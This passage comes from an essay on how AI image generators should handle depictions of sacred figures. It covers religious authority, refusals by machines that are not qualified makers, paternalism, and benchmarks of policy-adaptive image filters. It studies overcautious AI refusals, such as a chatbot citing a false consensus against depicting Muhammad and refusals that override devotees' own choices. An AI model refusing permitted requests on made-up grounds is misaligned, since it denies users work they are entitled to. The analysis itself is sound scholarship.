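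When photography reached the Muslim world, some jurists, including the Egyptian mufti Muhammad Bakhit, allowed it because a camera only captures a reflection of something God has already made. This argument doesn't cover an AI-generated portrait, because an image generator has no person in front of it, so the jurist has to treat the portrait more like a drawing. The concern about false likeness also applies fully to AI images. But al-Sistani's test concerns the dignity of the result, so a respectful generated picture might pass it.

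When Grok described a near-universal consensus to Laura Loomer, it left out al-Sistani and his followers. The description fits Sunni scholars today better, partly for reasons other than scholarship. Smarthistory points out that the followers of Ibn Abd al-Wahhab, an eighteenth-century reformer who opposed any hint of venerating a human being, gained influence abroad as Saudi Arabia grew rich. A system that judged Islamic opinion by the volume of text would treat the influence of that wealth as agreement.

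### The class at Hamline

In October 2022 Erika López Prater, who taught art history part-time at Hamline University in Minnesota, showed two of the manuscript paintings in an online class. One shows the angel Gabriel bringing the first revelation to Muhammad, whose face is visible. The other, from the Turkish biography, shows him veiled. She had warned students in the syllabus and warned them again just before showing the paintings. Aram Wedatalla, a student in the class and the president of the Muslim students' association, complained.

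A university administrator called the incident "undeniably inconsiderate, disrespectful and Islamophobic" in a message to students, and the university did not offer López Prater another course. Its leaders later wrote that respect for the Muslim students should have taken precedence over academic freedom. Jaylani Hussein, who led the Minnesota branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a civil rights group, sided with the students and called the showing Islamophobic.

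The Muslim Public Affairs Council, another American advocacy group, publicly defended López Prater and pointed out that a Muslim ruler had commissioned the first painting to honour the Prophet. The national office of the Council on American-Islamic Relations then contradicted the organisation's own branch. It said that it discouraged showing such pictures but had seen no evidence of bigotry, and that a professor analysing old paintings was different from someone trying to offend. The university withdrew the word "Islamophobic" in January 2023.

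Wedatalla's distress was sincere, but Hamline wrongly took the first Muslims it heard from as speaking for Islam, and so treated a Muslim artist's work as an attack on Muslims. López Prater sued, arguing that the university had penalised her for not conforming to a religious belief she did not share, and in September 2023 a federal judge allowed her religious discrimination claim to proceed. Image companies don't employ their users, but her argument is a warning for any institution that turns one side of a religious dispute into a general rule.

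### Hindu temples and lineages

Hindus have never had a body like the SGPC. Monastic orders, sectarian lineages and individual temples each have their own teachers, and nobody outside a lineage has to accept its guru. Some of the most senior figures are the Shankaracharyas, who head four monasteries that tradition traces to the philosopher Shankara. Even their titles can be contested, and rivals have fought in Indian courts for decades over the one at Jyotirmath, in the Himalayas.

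Hindu authorities disagreed about the consecration of a new statue of Rama at Ayodhya in January 2024. The Shankaracharya at Jyotirmath objected that the temple was unfinished, and his counterpart at Puri objected to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's planned role in the ceremony. The monasteries at Sringeri and Dwarka denied opposing it. An official of the temple's trust said the temple belonged to the Ramanandis, an order devoted to Rama, and so lay outside the Shankaracharyas' authority. The ceremony went ahead, and millions of pilgrims have since visited.

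Rules about form vary by temple too. Jagannath, a form of Vishnu whose main temple is at Puri, has huge round eyes and no hands or feet. Every twelve to nineteen years, hereditary servants of the temple oversee the carving of new images from neem wood. Varahamihira's warning that deficient limbs bring illness to the maker would rule out this figure if anyone applied it at Puri. An image generator that followed his text for all forms of Vishnu would wrongly give Jagannath hands.

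Ordinary devotees also judge images for themselves, like the Bangladeshi man who rejected a white-skinned Rama based on his own reading of scripture. Organised groups can be far stricter than the tradition they invoke. Hindu nationalists pursued the painter M. F. Husain, a Muslim, through the courts over his paintings of nude goddesses until he left India in 2006. Two years later the Delhi High Court dismissed obscenity charges against him and noted the long history of nudity in Indian religious art.

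Who has authority over a Hindu image depends on which temple or lineage the image belongs to. The Puri temple can say what Jagannath looks like, but it has no special standing on Ganesha. Many popular gods belong to no single temple, so a company will find several correct forms of them and nobody who can choose between those forms.

### Criteria for a spokesman

In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin studies people who speak for a group without being formally chosen, such as Martin Luther King and Greta Thunberg. She calls them informal political representatives. In her account, the audience makes someone a representative. Once journalists or officials treat a person as speaking for a group, that person's words affect how the group fares, even if its members never agreed to this and sometimes even if the person didn't want the role. She argues that these representatives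 acquire duties to the people they speak for, such as consulting them and taking their criticism seriously.

An image company can give a religious spokesman influence by acting on his statements, as other firms did with Rajan Zed. Zed, who runs a small Hindu organisation in Nevada, has for years asked firms to withdraw goods that show Hindu deities, and several have complied. He may well express what many Hindus feel, but no Hindu institution authorised him to speak for a billion people.

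Formal office doesn't fully avoid this problem, even though a company can check who holds it. Only Sikhs in Punjab and nearby parts of northern India elect the SGPC, which Moudgil calls a representative body of Sikhs across the world. Since 2016 the law has barred those who cut their hair from voting, and the SGPC held no general election for more than a decade after 2011. Canada's 2021 census counted about 770,000 Sikhs, none of whom can vote in SGPC elections from Canada. For them, the SGPC is an informal representative in Salkin's sense, even though it is an official body in Amritsar.

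A religious officeholder can also serve the interests of whoever controls the appointment. The SGPC removed the previous Jathedar in March 2025, three months after he imposed a religious punishment on Badal, whose party has long dominated the SGPC. The journalist Jaspal Singh Sidhu told The Wire that the ruling against Mann, issued months before a state election, was "politically motivated".

Members' acceptance of an authority is better evidence, but only if they accept it on the point at issue. Mann went to the Akal Takht when it summoned him in January 2026, so he recognised its standing. *Punjab CM Mann rejects Akal Takht accusation of him 'Guru Dokhi'* (Bajwa, 2026) reports that when it ruled against him, he rejected the finding and said his opponents were misusing religion. A Sikh can likewise revere the Akal Takht and keep *Chaar Sahibzaade* for the children. Surveys could show how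 many do. Nguyen and Strohl's test, that many members share a wish and few dissent, needs such figures, but nobody has collected them for most religious rules about images.

Learning is the traditional basis of authority in Islam. A Sunni scholar's fatwa is an opinion, and a believer who doubts it can usually ask another scholar. Shia believers follow the rulings of a senior jurist they choose. Learning helps exclude bad answers, such as the claim that Muslims have never painted the Prophet, but al-Sistani and the scholars of al-Azhar are all learned, and they disagree. Learning also doesn't show that a community consents to a scholar speaking for it. An expert on Sikh scripture can judge whether a verse is genuine without having any right to decide who may illustrate it.

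A group's openness to dissent doesn't by itself show that it speaks for a tradition, since a discussion group of a dozen people can be very open. But openness does affect how much to infer from silence. PTC News reports that the gathering of May 2025 unanimously concluded that no depiction of the Gurus in film or animation was permissible. The Tribune reports that the Jathedar asked filmmakers to wait for guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with a settled and total ban. Unanimity among the scholars at the meeting would be strong evidence if those who agreed with Dharam Singh felt free to say so, but much weaker evidence if they had reason to fear public condemnation.

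By these standards the Akal Takht has a good claim to state the Sikh rule on AI videos. It holds the office, most politicians and filmmakers treat it as the authority, it consulted scholars, and the critic who spoke up wanted a stricter rule. Its claim over still pictures is weaker because it has not made a rule about them. Al-Sistani can speak for his followers and al-Azhar for those who look to it, so a company can truthfully say that most Sunni authorities forbid depicting the Prophet, but not that Islam forbids it.

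### Members whom their leaders can harm

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin gave a reason to be suspicious even of widely accepted leaders. In "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997), she argued that liberal states usually negotiate minority group rights with older men, who benefit from the customs those rights protect. She wanted women to take a full part in these negotiations, especially young women, because older women may have come to defend the same customs.

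Her point applies to the bodies that would advise an image company. The five clergy who issued the December order are men. NewsDrum names nine participants in the AI panel's first meeting, all with the name Singh, which Sikh men take. The SGPC's notice of the 2022 ban lists twenty people present besides its president, one of them a woman. Sikh women may support the ban as strongly as men do, and a rule against animating the Gurus doesn't obviously burden them more. The risk is greater with maker rules that exclude people by sex or caste, because the people excluded have no vote on the rule.

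In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar called the general problem the paradox of multicultural vulnerability, in which a policy that protects a minority from outsiders can leave some of its members more exposed to harm from insiders. One of her cases concerns Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico. The tribe accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not those of women who did, so it refused to enrol hers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she could not challenge the rule in federal court, because such a suit would intrude on the tribe's self-government.

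A company that tried to admit authorised Wandjina painters could accidentally repeat that injustice. If it based its eligibility test on Blundell's account, in which clan membership passes from father to child, it would exclude artists who belong through their mothers, even though the native title claimants counted them as members.

Shachar proposed dividing authority over a contested matter between the state and religious authorities so that neither holds all of it, and letting members turn to one when the other fails them. She had family law in mind, where a religious court might decide whether a couple are married and a state court might divide their property. An image company could similarly let the SGPC certify which text of the scripture is authentic and which films have its approval, without letting it decide whether a Sikh mother may generate a picture of Guru Nanak for her child.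 A user whom the tradition's leaders exclude would still have someone to appeal to.

### Choosing a spokesman and declining to choose

At present the Akal Takht has to persuade people to follow its orders. Rathee took down his video after the Akal Takht condemned it, but the Akal Takht had to ask governments to stop *Hind Di Chadar*. If a large AI company adopted its order, the rule would apply to every request, including those from Sikhs who disagree and live far beyond the Akal Takht's reach, and the SGPC would no longer need to convince them.

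The power to approve exceptions would matter as much. The SGPC bought the rights to one animated film and let a friendly government use it for publicity, then helped stop a later film by the same producer. It may have changed its mind sincerely, since complaints had grown. But if filmmakers also needed its approval to use the best image tools, they would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the party that controls the SGPC. Rival Sikh bodies would have a reason to compete for the same recognition from AI companies.

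A company can also make a provisional rule permanent in practice. The SGPC made its 2022 ban provisional, and in May 2025 the Jathedar said that guidelines were still to come, but engineers who put a ban into a filter may never look at it again. They could reduce this risk by recording which body made the rule and when, and by checking it each year. *Sikhi and AI* (2026), a conference paper about recent Sikh controversies, argues for showing users where religious material comes from. In a refusal, this would mean telling the user that the Akal Takht forbids AI videos of the Gurus, instead of saying that Sikhism does.

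A company that declines to pick a spokesman still favours some members over others. If it generates every picture on request, the members who accept pictures get what they want, and those who object lose whatever control they had. If a Shia student asks for a respectful picture of the Prophet and a Sunni classmate would be hurt by it, the company favours one of them whether it generates the picture or refuses. The company may have a good argument for leaving the decision to the user, but that is still a position on who should decide, and al-Azhar would reject it.

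Even when the company takes no position, its system's output reflects one. A language model asked to depict "Guru Nanak" still has to add a beard, a turban and a robe colour, and it will tend to take them from the pictures most common in its training data. Nobody elected the painters of those pictures to speak for Sikhs either. The same thing happens with text. Asia Samachar's *‘Sikh GPT’ raises alarm after inaccuracies found in Gurbani content* describes an app, separate from the Sikh institutions, that answered questions about the religion and presented fabricated verses. Its makers had attached disclaimers, but a teenager who can't recognise a false verse still wouldn't know which ones to doubt.

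## Refusing because the machine is not a qualified maker

Once a company has settled whose rule to follow, it may find that the rule allows an image only from a qualified maker. Its system could then decline because it lacks a qualification that the tradition requires of anyone who makes the image. This is a competence-conditional refusal, and it lasts only as long as the system lacks the qualification.

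Grok's refusal to draw Muhammad was different, because it cited a consensus against anyone making such a picture, however qualified. A medical student who declines to operate because they aren't yet qualified doesn't think surgery is wrong, and expects to operate one day. An AI system that declines for the same reason can send the user to an icon painter or to the artists at Mowanjum.

An AI system might lack the skill to get the image right. It might lack status, because it holds no office, has no ancestors and has received no initiation. Or it might lack the right state of mind, because it can't pray, meditate or intend to make something holy. A single complaint often combines these objections. The National Catholic Reporter writer who found generated pictures of Christ objected that they turn the Greek letters in his halo into gibberish, and also that Orthodox icon painters go through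 apprenticeship and spiritual formation. Spelling the letters correctly would answer only the first objection.

Engineers can give a machine the skill a maker needs, but only the tradition's own authorities can give it the required status, and they can grant only some kinds. Elders who can authorise an outsider could in principle authorise a machine, but nobody can give it Worrorra descent. The required state of mind is even harder to supply. A system can print a Torah scribe's declaration of intention, just as a recording can play one, but Jewish law requires somebody who means the words. Improving the system's pictures would not be evidence that anybody means them.

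An image generator avoids several of the vices the Stoglav listed, such as drunkenness, theft and envy of other painters, but only because it has no appetites. It therefore doesn't meet the bishops' standard, which was that painters should have mastered their appetites.

### How accurate the pictures are

For *Seeing The Words* (2025), Makimei, Wang and van Peursen gave five biblical passages to DALL·E 2, Midjourney and seven versions of Stable Diffusion in June 2023 and collected 7,116 pictures. DALL·E 2 did worst. Its pictures of the Last Supper were mostly incomprehensible lettering, and software found no people in more than 90% of them. Midjourney often placed a middle-aged man near the centre with others around him, though some of the hands had too many fingers.

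The passage about the Last Supper was too long for DALL·E 2, so the researchers removed punctuation and common words from it, which may have caused some of the nonsense. They also judged accuracy partly by comparing the images with Renaissance and Baroque paintings, so a generator could do well by repeating European painters' ideas about ancient Judea. The software that counted people also made mistakes, such as classifying the apparent Jesus in one picture as a woman.

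Two years later the mistakes were subtler. For *From Verse to Vision*, Chrostowski and Najda (2025) asked ChatGPT in June 2025 to draw the baptism of Jesus and the Last Supper. They made two requests for each scene, one plain and one asking for Catholic symbolism. The plain baptism had no halo, and the plain supper had fewer than twelve apostles. The requests for symbolism produced plenty of symbols, but the researchers thought the system had merely stuck them on. In the Last Supper, a cross hung above Jesus, although the meal took place before his crucifixion. The baptism included the words "Ecce Agnus Dei" ("Behold the Lamb of God"), which come from John's gospel, although the request had named Matthew's.

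That last criticism is too strict. Painters have long given John the Baptist a scroll with those words, and he holds one in Verrocchio's *Baptism of Christ*, which the researchers themselves recommend for comparison. Four pictures, each a first attempt, also can't show how often the system goes wrong.

Image generators sometimes get Hindu deities plainly wrong. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) asked students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India to look for failures in these systems. For each prompt, students saw 12 pictures from several models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, without the models' names. More than 500 students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures that they considered harmful. A request from Karnataka for Varaha, the boar-headed form of Vishnu, produced the elephant-headed Ganesha. In Punjab, the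 goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of her *veena*, a traditional stringed instrument, and often had the wrong number of hands.

The students submitted only failures, so the collection shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. It also shows that skill involves more than following the customer's instructions. One student asked for a man offering tulsi leaves to Ganesha on the eve of the god's festival, and marked the result as inappropriate. The fault was in the request, so a system that followed instructions more closely would have made the same picture. A trained painter might have asked the customer about the leaves. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a system should respond in such cases.

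*CULTURALFRAMES* (2025) is the best source for an error rate. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 983 prompts about customs in ten countries, about one in seven on religion, and ran them through four models. Three people from the relevant country rated each of the 3,637 pictures. In 44% of the ratings, the picture got less than full marks for matching the prompt and its cultural context. About half of these lower ratings were only for something the prompt had named, and 31% were only for something it had left unsaid. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding can show the couple exchanging vows but omit the sacred fire. The best model, from OpenAI, averaged 0.85 out of 1.

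Those figures count a partly correct picture as a miss, and the raters often disagreed with one another. The researchers also had a language model add the missing people, objects and setting to 200 of the worst prompts, and an automatic score for the new pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The score follows human judgement only loosely, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the language model could evidently supply many of the missing details, and someone only had to include them in the image model's prompt.

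Newer systems are better, but researchers have mostly tested them on other subjects. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) scored them on scientific illustrations. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 0.66 for following instructions, up from 0.60 for its predecessor, but only 0.33 for "reasoning enrichment", up from 0.29. If that pattern holds for sacred art, a system will draw what the user describes long before it can reliably add the details a trained painter would include without being asked.

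*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) comes closer to the subject, with a prompt for Vishnu with eight arms. Its checklist of 33 questions covers, among other things, whether Vishnu, a throne and any weapons are visible. A picture could pass such checks with Vishnu's discus in the wrong hand. Placement matters because a traditional scheme gives the four-armed Vishnu 24 named forms, one for each way of distributing a conch, discus, mace and lotus among his hands (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). A system that draws all four objects but places them at random has one chance in 24 of drawing the form the user named.

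No one seems to have tested the newest models on sacred images and had people from the traditions mark the results. Such a test would be fairly easy to run because many of the rules are measurable. For example, a Tibetan painter could check a Buddha's proportions with a ruler. Human painters also make mistakes, such as misspelling inscriptions, so a model should pass if its error rate is no higher than that of makers the tradition already accepts.

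A refusal for lack of skill should apply to one figure at a time and end once the system can depict that figure accurately. Until then, such refusals would affect small traditions most, because their figures are rarer in the training data. When a woman in the study by Das and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, it answered about the god Rama. A system that could depict Rama but not Ramthakur should refuse only Ramthakur, though it could also ask her for a photograph or a description to work from.

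### Herzfeld on the painter, the worshipper and the community

Orthodox icon painting looks like an ideal job for a machine because painters have to follow earlier icons instead of inventing. Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar of theology and computing, starts from this observation in her conference paper *Is an AI-generated Icon an Icon?* (2024). She considers generated icons from the perspectives of the painter, the worshipper and the Church community.

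The painter approaches a saint through prayer, and the finished icon joins painter, saint and viewer in a relationship. An AI system can't pray, so it can't take the painter's place in that relationship. Herzfeld also worries that relying on such systems could be "spiritually deskilling" for human painters. Worshippers lose less. They already pray before paper prints and screens, and a generated icon could also bring them closer to a saint, though it could just as easily mislead them about the faith. The system troubles the community because it belongs neither to the faithful nor to the communion of saints, and lets anyone make an icon without contact with either.

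She also draws on the argument Orthodox theologians made for icons in the eighth century, that God had taken a material body in Christ. In her view, an icon of egg, wood and mineral pigment honours that embodiment, whereas an image made of numbers recalls Docetism, the early heresy that Christ only seemed to have a body.

The argument about matter is too broad, since it applies equally to a photograph of a painted icon viewed on a phone. Printing the generated picture and mounting it on wood would also meet most of the objection.

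The argument from prayer has support among working painters. Elena Neigum, who teaches iconography in Philadelphia, quotes the Russian theologian Pavel Florensky in *Elena Neigum on the Icon as Silent Theology* (2025): "The icon is not painted but written in prayer." But Neigum also describes an icon as something the painter receives and passes on faithfully, without imagination, which a good copying machine could do. And Nicodemus, the monk who opposed blessing icons, thought believers should venerate an icon as soon as they saw it, and didn't tell them to ask first whether the painter had prayed. On his account, the painter has a duty to pray, but an icon by a lazy or faithless painter is still an icon. The lack of prayer may make a generated icon inferior, as some monks consider prints to be, but it doesn't make it wrong for a company to produce one.

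Herzfeld's best argument is about deskilling. Even if a machine could pray, parishes that used it to make icons would train fewer people in the fasting and contemplation that icon painting involves. This is a reason for a parish to commission a painter, but a much weaker reason for an AI system to refuse a student who wants a picture of Saint Nicholas for their phone and was never going to hire anyone.

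Other objections are about the picture, though they seem to concern the machine's inner life. *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah, 2025) examines Midjourney's versions of the finding of Moses and doubts that such a system could achieve an author's intention or theological depth. If viewers can see the lack of depth, a later model might correct it. A 2024 essay in *Christianity Today* grants that machines may come to sculpt as well as Michelangelo and encourages Christian artists to prefer restraint to dazzling effects, but a designer could also request restraint in a prompt.

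### Whether the user is the maker

Defenders of image generators often reply that the system is only a brush and the user is the artist. Daniel Mitsui, a Catholic artist, answers them in *I Am Not a Paintbrush* (2025) by describing a commission he received. A dentist asked him for a drawing of Saint Apollonia, the patron saint of dentistry. The dentist wanted the saint to look a little like the dentist's niece, and wanted lilac and gold in the borders. Mitsui decided the style, composition and lettering, and added a cross-section of a molar in which Saint George fights the mythical tooth-worm. If typing a request makes somebody an artist, he argues, then the dentist, who would ordinarily be called the patron, drew Saint Apollonia and Mitsui was the brush.

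Mitsui is right about a user who types one sentence and accepts the result. The comparison works less well for a Worrorra artist who uploads her own drawing of a Wandjina and asks the system to clean up the background, because she has decided everything the elders' rule covers. A sensible test is who decided the features the tradition regulates, and most users of an image generator decide few of them.

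Jewish law has dealt with a similar question about matzah for the Passover Seder, a ritual meal. The maker must intend this matzah for the commandment. In 1859 Solomon Kluger, a rabbi in Brody in what is now Ukraine, ruled against matzah-making machines, partly because a machine can't intend anything. Joseph Saul Nathanson of nearby Lemberg allowed them. Many Orthodox Jews now accept machine matzah if the person who runs the machine supplies the intention, while others eat only handmade matzah at the Seder. So a tradition can accept the operator's intention when a machine does the making, but its members may disagree, and a software company has no standing to decide for them.

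The brush argument is also limited, because if the user is the maker, the user needs the qualification. It therefore helps only people who already have it, such as an authorised artist, an initiated thangka painter or, in some Hindu practice, anyone who sincerely worships the god.

### Fifteen Hindus in Bangladesh

One such worshipper, a 29-year-old man, told Das and colleagues that AI pictures could help with *dhyana*, or meditation. He said that scripture describes the deities in general terms and encourages each devotee to imagine a chosen deity according to their own feeling and state of mind. In his account, the devotion has to come from the devotee, and he doesn't discuss whether the machine has any.

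The researchers interviewed him and 14 others between June 2024 and April 2026, in Bengali or English, for about 40 minutes each. The ten men and five women were aged 25 to 63 and came from various castes. The researchers found many of them through personal networks and Facebook groups and chose people who knew something about generative AI. The interviews therefore show how believers who have used the systems reason, but not what Bangladesh's 13 million Hindus think.

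The same man objected to the pale Rama because, he said, the *Ramayana* compares Rama's dark colour to a field of grass. He feared that people who seldom read scripture would accept the altered version as authentic. He also complained that generators depict the monkey god Hanuman as angry and aggressive, when the Hanuman he grew up with was wise and compassionate. Others disliked sexualised pictures of goddesses, whom Hindus often address as mother. These objections concern the system's skill, and better pictures would resolve them.

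The 31-year-old non-Brahmin man who called AI a loophole around the caste norms on touching scripture also used it when he was unsure whether he was ritually clean enough to handle a holy book. He doubted the accuracy of the answers but liked being able to ask without anyone judging him. The machine's lack of status helped him, since a priest might have refused.

Several participants accepted pictures of deities but not deities that talk. Another man of 31 had seen videos in which Krishna gives advice about teenage romance that isn't in the *Bhagavad Gita*. He and his friends used to laugh at such invented quotations and call them "Instagram Gita". He said that now that a realistic Krishna speaks the lines, laughing at them feels like laughing at the god. A man of 27 described videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens years of bad luck to anyone who doesn't share them. A woman of 25 thought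 such videos exploited people who depend emotionally on their faith.

The man who welcomed meditation pictures was among the critics. Meeting a deity takes years of discipline, he said, so an app in which Krishna answers questions imitates something sacred without the effort behind it. The missing discipline is the user's, although the objection sounds like one about the machine's state of mind. A 35-year-old man did object to something the machine lacks, which is knowledge of the person it advises. In the *Gita*, Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna after knowing him through many births, but a chatbot based on the book gave this man confident answers without knowing him at all.

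### Soft and hard paternalism

A refusal would have kept the first man from getting his meditation picture, and he could fairly ask why that was the company's business. If the company refused because it thought a picture from an unqualified machine would be bad for his devotion, it would be acting paternalistically.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only when it isn't fully voluntary, for instance because the person is ignorant, confused or a child, or when someone needs time to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides the choices of adults who know what they are doing. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A passer-by may hold him back long enough to tell him, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river.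 If the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let him.

The user who asks for Varaha and receives Ganesha may be like the man at the bridge. Someone new to Hinduism could mistake the elephant-headed figure for Varaha and pray to the wrong form. Soft paternalism allows the system to stop and tell them, but not to keep refusing once they understand and still want the picture, perhaps as an example of what AI gets wrong.

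Almost every devotee who asks software for a picture knows that the software hasn't prayed or fasted. Refusing for the devotee's own good is therefore hard paternalism, and it rests on a view of devotion that the devotee may reject for religious reasons. The Bangladeshi man had a reasonable explanation of why the picture would help him, based on what he believed scripture encourages.

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that refusing to help someone can be paternalistic if the refuser puts their own judgement in place of that person's on a matter that is the person's to decide. A librarian who won't fetch an adult a book because it might upset him treats him like a child, even if the bookshop across the street stocks it. How the user meditates is at least as much his own decision as what he reads, so a company that declines to help may still be overriding his judgement, even though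 he can draw the picture or commission it.

### Refusing for someone else's sake

The company could also argue that its refusal isn't paternalistic because it is meant to protect other people from being hurt or misled by the picture, not to protect the user.

Not being a qualified maker is a good reason for an AI system to refuse to depict the Wandjina. The custodians object to any outsider making the image, however well it is drawn, and a machine that nobody has authorised is an outsider. To respect their claim, the system should refuse until the elders authorise it or a particular user.

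But a refusal can be wrong without being paternalistic. Suppose a chatbot declined to explain scripture to the man who isn't a Brahmin, on the ground that neither of them was qualified. It would be helping to enforce a hierarchy that excludes him, rather than acting for his own good. Okin and Shachar saw this danger in protecting a group through its leaders. Lack of status is therefore a good reason to refuse when a vulnerable community's rule serves as one of Kymlicka's external protections, but a bad one when the rule keeps some of its members below others.

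Lack of skill can also harm other people, as the man who saw the pale Rama feared. A wrong picture misleads everyone who trusts it if it appears in a schoolbook, and almost nobody if a devotee keeps it on his own phone, but the system can't predict where the picture will be used. It can usually avoid the problem by drawing Rama dark. Refusal makes sense only when there is good reason to think the system will get the figure wrong and the user has no way to correct it.

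Another argument for refusing is that a system that supplies an "icon" on request may suggest that it can do what an icon painter does, so declining would be more honest. The machine's state of mind does limit what the company should claim for the picture, but it isn't a reason to withhold it, because the system can say that it has drawn Saint Nicholas in the style of an icon, that no painter prayed over the picture and that the user's priest may not accept it.

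An app in which Krishna answers the user's questions is different, because it presents the software's sentences as Krishna's. Das and colleagues conclude that systems should avoid speaking in the first person as a deity and should never offer their output as a blessing, prophecy or punishment. Refusing to do either is honest, and it protects people like the frightened recipients of the Lakshmi videos.

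The researchers' rule may be slightly too broad. Hindus have long let people speak as gods. At Ramnagar, near Varanasi, Brahmin boys play Rama and his brothers every year in a month-long drama, and the audience worships them. The boys follow special rules of conduct during the performances and speak words from an established text. A children's cartoon in which Krishna recites real verses from the *Gita* is closer to that drama than to the romance videos. A company could allow such a cartoon and still refuse to invent new words for a god or to let an app answer prayers in his name.

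### What a warning can do

A warning is a good remedy for ignorance. A user who reads that the system often confuses Varaha with Ganesha can check the picture or look for a better one, and soft paternalism requires nothing more. Warnings work best when they are specific, since a beginner can't learn from "AI can make mistakes" which head Varaha should have. But a system that can write a specific warning can usually correct the picture, which is better.

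The warning reaches only the first user. Someone who copies the picture into a parish bulletin will probably leave out the text, and parishioners will see Christ with the wrong letters in his halo and no explanation. A mark within the image lasts longer, but people can crop it out.

Warnings that content is AI-generated do almost nothing for people who already know this and still object. The man who could no longer laugh at the Krishna videos knew that AI had made them. Das and colleagues therefore say that religious AI systems need more than such a warning.

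## Putting the same requests through different policies

Suppose four users ask an image generator for pictures of sacred figures. An art-history student wants Muhammad in the style of a medieval Persian painting. A devotee wants Krishna, the deity she has chosen to meditate on. An Orthodox parish wants an icon of Saint Nicholas to venerate, and a tourist shop wants Wandjina figures for T-shirts.

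A company could allow all four requests without restriction, refuse them all, or defer to a named authority on each subject. Under a middle policy, the system would generate the picture by default and state the tradition's rule and where believers dispute it. It would refuse only mockery and false claims of consecration or religious approval.

| Request | Free generation | Blanket refusal | Deference to a named authority | Middle policy |
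|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student: Muhammad in a medieval Persian style | Draws him | Refuses | Refuses under al-Azhar; draws him respectfully under al-Sistani | Draws him and explains that Muslim authorities disagree |
| Devotee: Krishna for meditation | Draws him | Refuses | Follows her temple or lineage, if she has one | Draws him and mentions any dispute about his form |
| Parish: icon of Saint Nicholas | Draws a new composition | Refuses | Sends the parish to its bishop, or copies an icon he has approved | Draws him, but won't describe the picture as blessed or approved |
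| Shop: Wandjina T-shirts | Draws them | Refuses | Refuses unless the elders agree | Draws them and explains the elders' rule, but won't add "authorised by the elders" |

Free generation and the middle policy produce a picture in every row, and differ only in what the system writes beside it. That text is useful to the student, who is studying the subject, and it partly provides the disclosure of interpretive choices that Das and colleagues asked for. But unless the middle policy makes an exception for the Wandjina, it gives the Wandjina's custodians little more than free generation does. A shopkeeper who had never heard of the elders' rule might drop the idea after reading the text, as the graffiti artist in Perth did once the women had explained the rule to him, but a shopkeeper who doesn't care about the rule already has the artwork.

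Blanket refusal gives the custodians what they want, except that it also shuts out their own artists. In the other rows it withholds something that at least part of the tradition permits. The student loses least, because libraries have put many of the original paintings online. The devotee may have no other way to get the picture she has in mind.

Under a policy of deference, the student gets opposite answers depending on which authority the company picks. A compromise that veils the Prophet's face would spoil the exercise, because the early painters showed his face.

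The parish would get a copy of an approved icon, much as it could from a printer.

### Giving a filter a written rule

A company would need software to apply whichever policy it chose. An ordinary image filter is trained on a fixed set of forbidden categories, so its developers have to retrain it when the rules change. A policy-adaptive guardrail instead takes the rule as text and checks each picture against it. An engineer would only have to edit that text to switch from al-Azhar's position to al-Sistani's.

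Piao and colleagues, whose five policies gave such different counts of unsafe pictures, started their benchmark from an existing collection of harmful images. They used an image editor to make a harmless version of each one, changing as little as possible, such as turning a weapon into a camera. A filter therefore had to detect the harmful detail instead of relying on the general look of the scene. People then labelled the pictures under each policy.

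Google's Gemini wrote the policies, which run from L1, the most permissive, to L5. L1 allows religious symbols in pictures that some people would find blasphemous. L5, the policy of an imaginary theocracy, forbids cartoons that mock God or the prophets and any satirical or commercial use of holy symbols, but it lists reverent pictures of prophets as safe.

The strictest policy in the benchmark would therefore allow the student's depiction of Muhammad, which al-Azhar would forbid. It would block the T-shirts if the filter recognised a Wandjina as a holy symbol. It might also block the Krishna request, since it forbids presenting other doctrines as valid paths to salvation. Real religious rules don't fall on a single scale from lax to strict, so a company can't satisfy every tradition by choosing the strictest setting.

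The researchers trained their own filter in two stages. In the first, they trained the model to describe the harmful details in about 100,000 pictures without judging them. The model's own captions tended to omit those details, so a second model added them. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that are rewarded. The model received a picture and a policy, gave a verdict with reasons, and was rewarded if the verdict matched the correct label under that policy.

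The benchmark scores filters out of 100, averaged over the five policies, and penalises both missed violations and false alarms. A model trained only to imitate the right answers under L1 called every picture safe, so it scored 100 under L1 and zero under the other four policies. QwenGuard-7B, an existing filter, averaged 32.8. The researchers' best version averaged 49.4, but the general-purpose model they started from already averaged 48.7. Their method helped far more on another test that used a single policy, raising the score from 41.7 to 72.2. So the paper shows more progress in recognising harmful pictures than in switching between rules.

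*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters can judge the same picture correctly when the policy changes. It combined 265 pictures with different sets of policies to make 2,000 test cases. On the main score, a filter gets credit only if it judges a picture correctly both under a policy that allows it and under one that forbids it. A filter that blocks everything scores zero because it gets only half of each pair right.

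On this measure, a version of the filter by Piao and colleagues scored 4 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 50.6, though both companies now have newer models that may do better. The researchers' own filter, which they trained on matched pairs of this kind, scored 72.1. Under policies that were not in its training data, it judged about 70% of cases correctly, compared with 90% for people.

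One of the benchmark's seven categories is cultural and religious sensitivity. But Song and colleagues derive every label from facts about the picture, such as whether it contains a real weapon, so a filter of this kind still can't apply a rule about who may make the picture.

Both papers measure how well software applies a rule that someone has already chosen. A perfect filter could apply either al-Azhar's position or al-Sistani's, but the company would still have to decide which position to use.

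### Counting the mistakes

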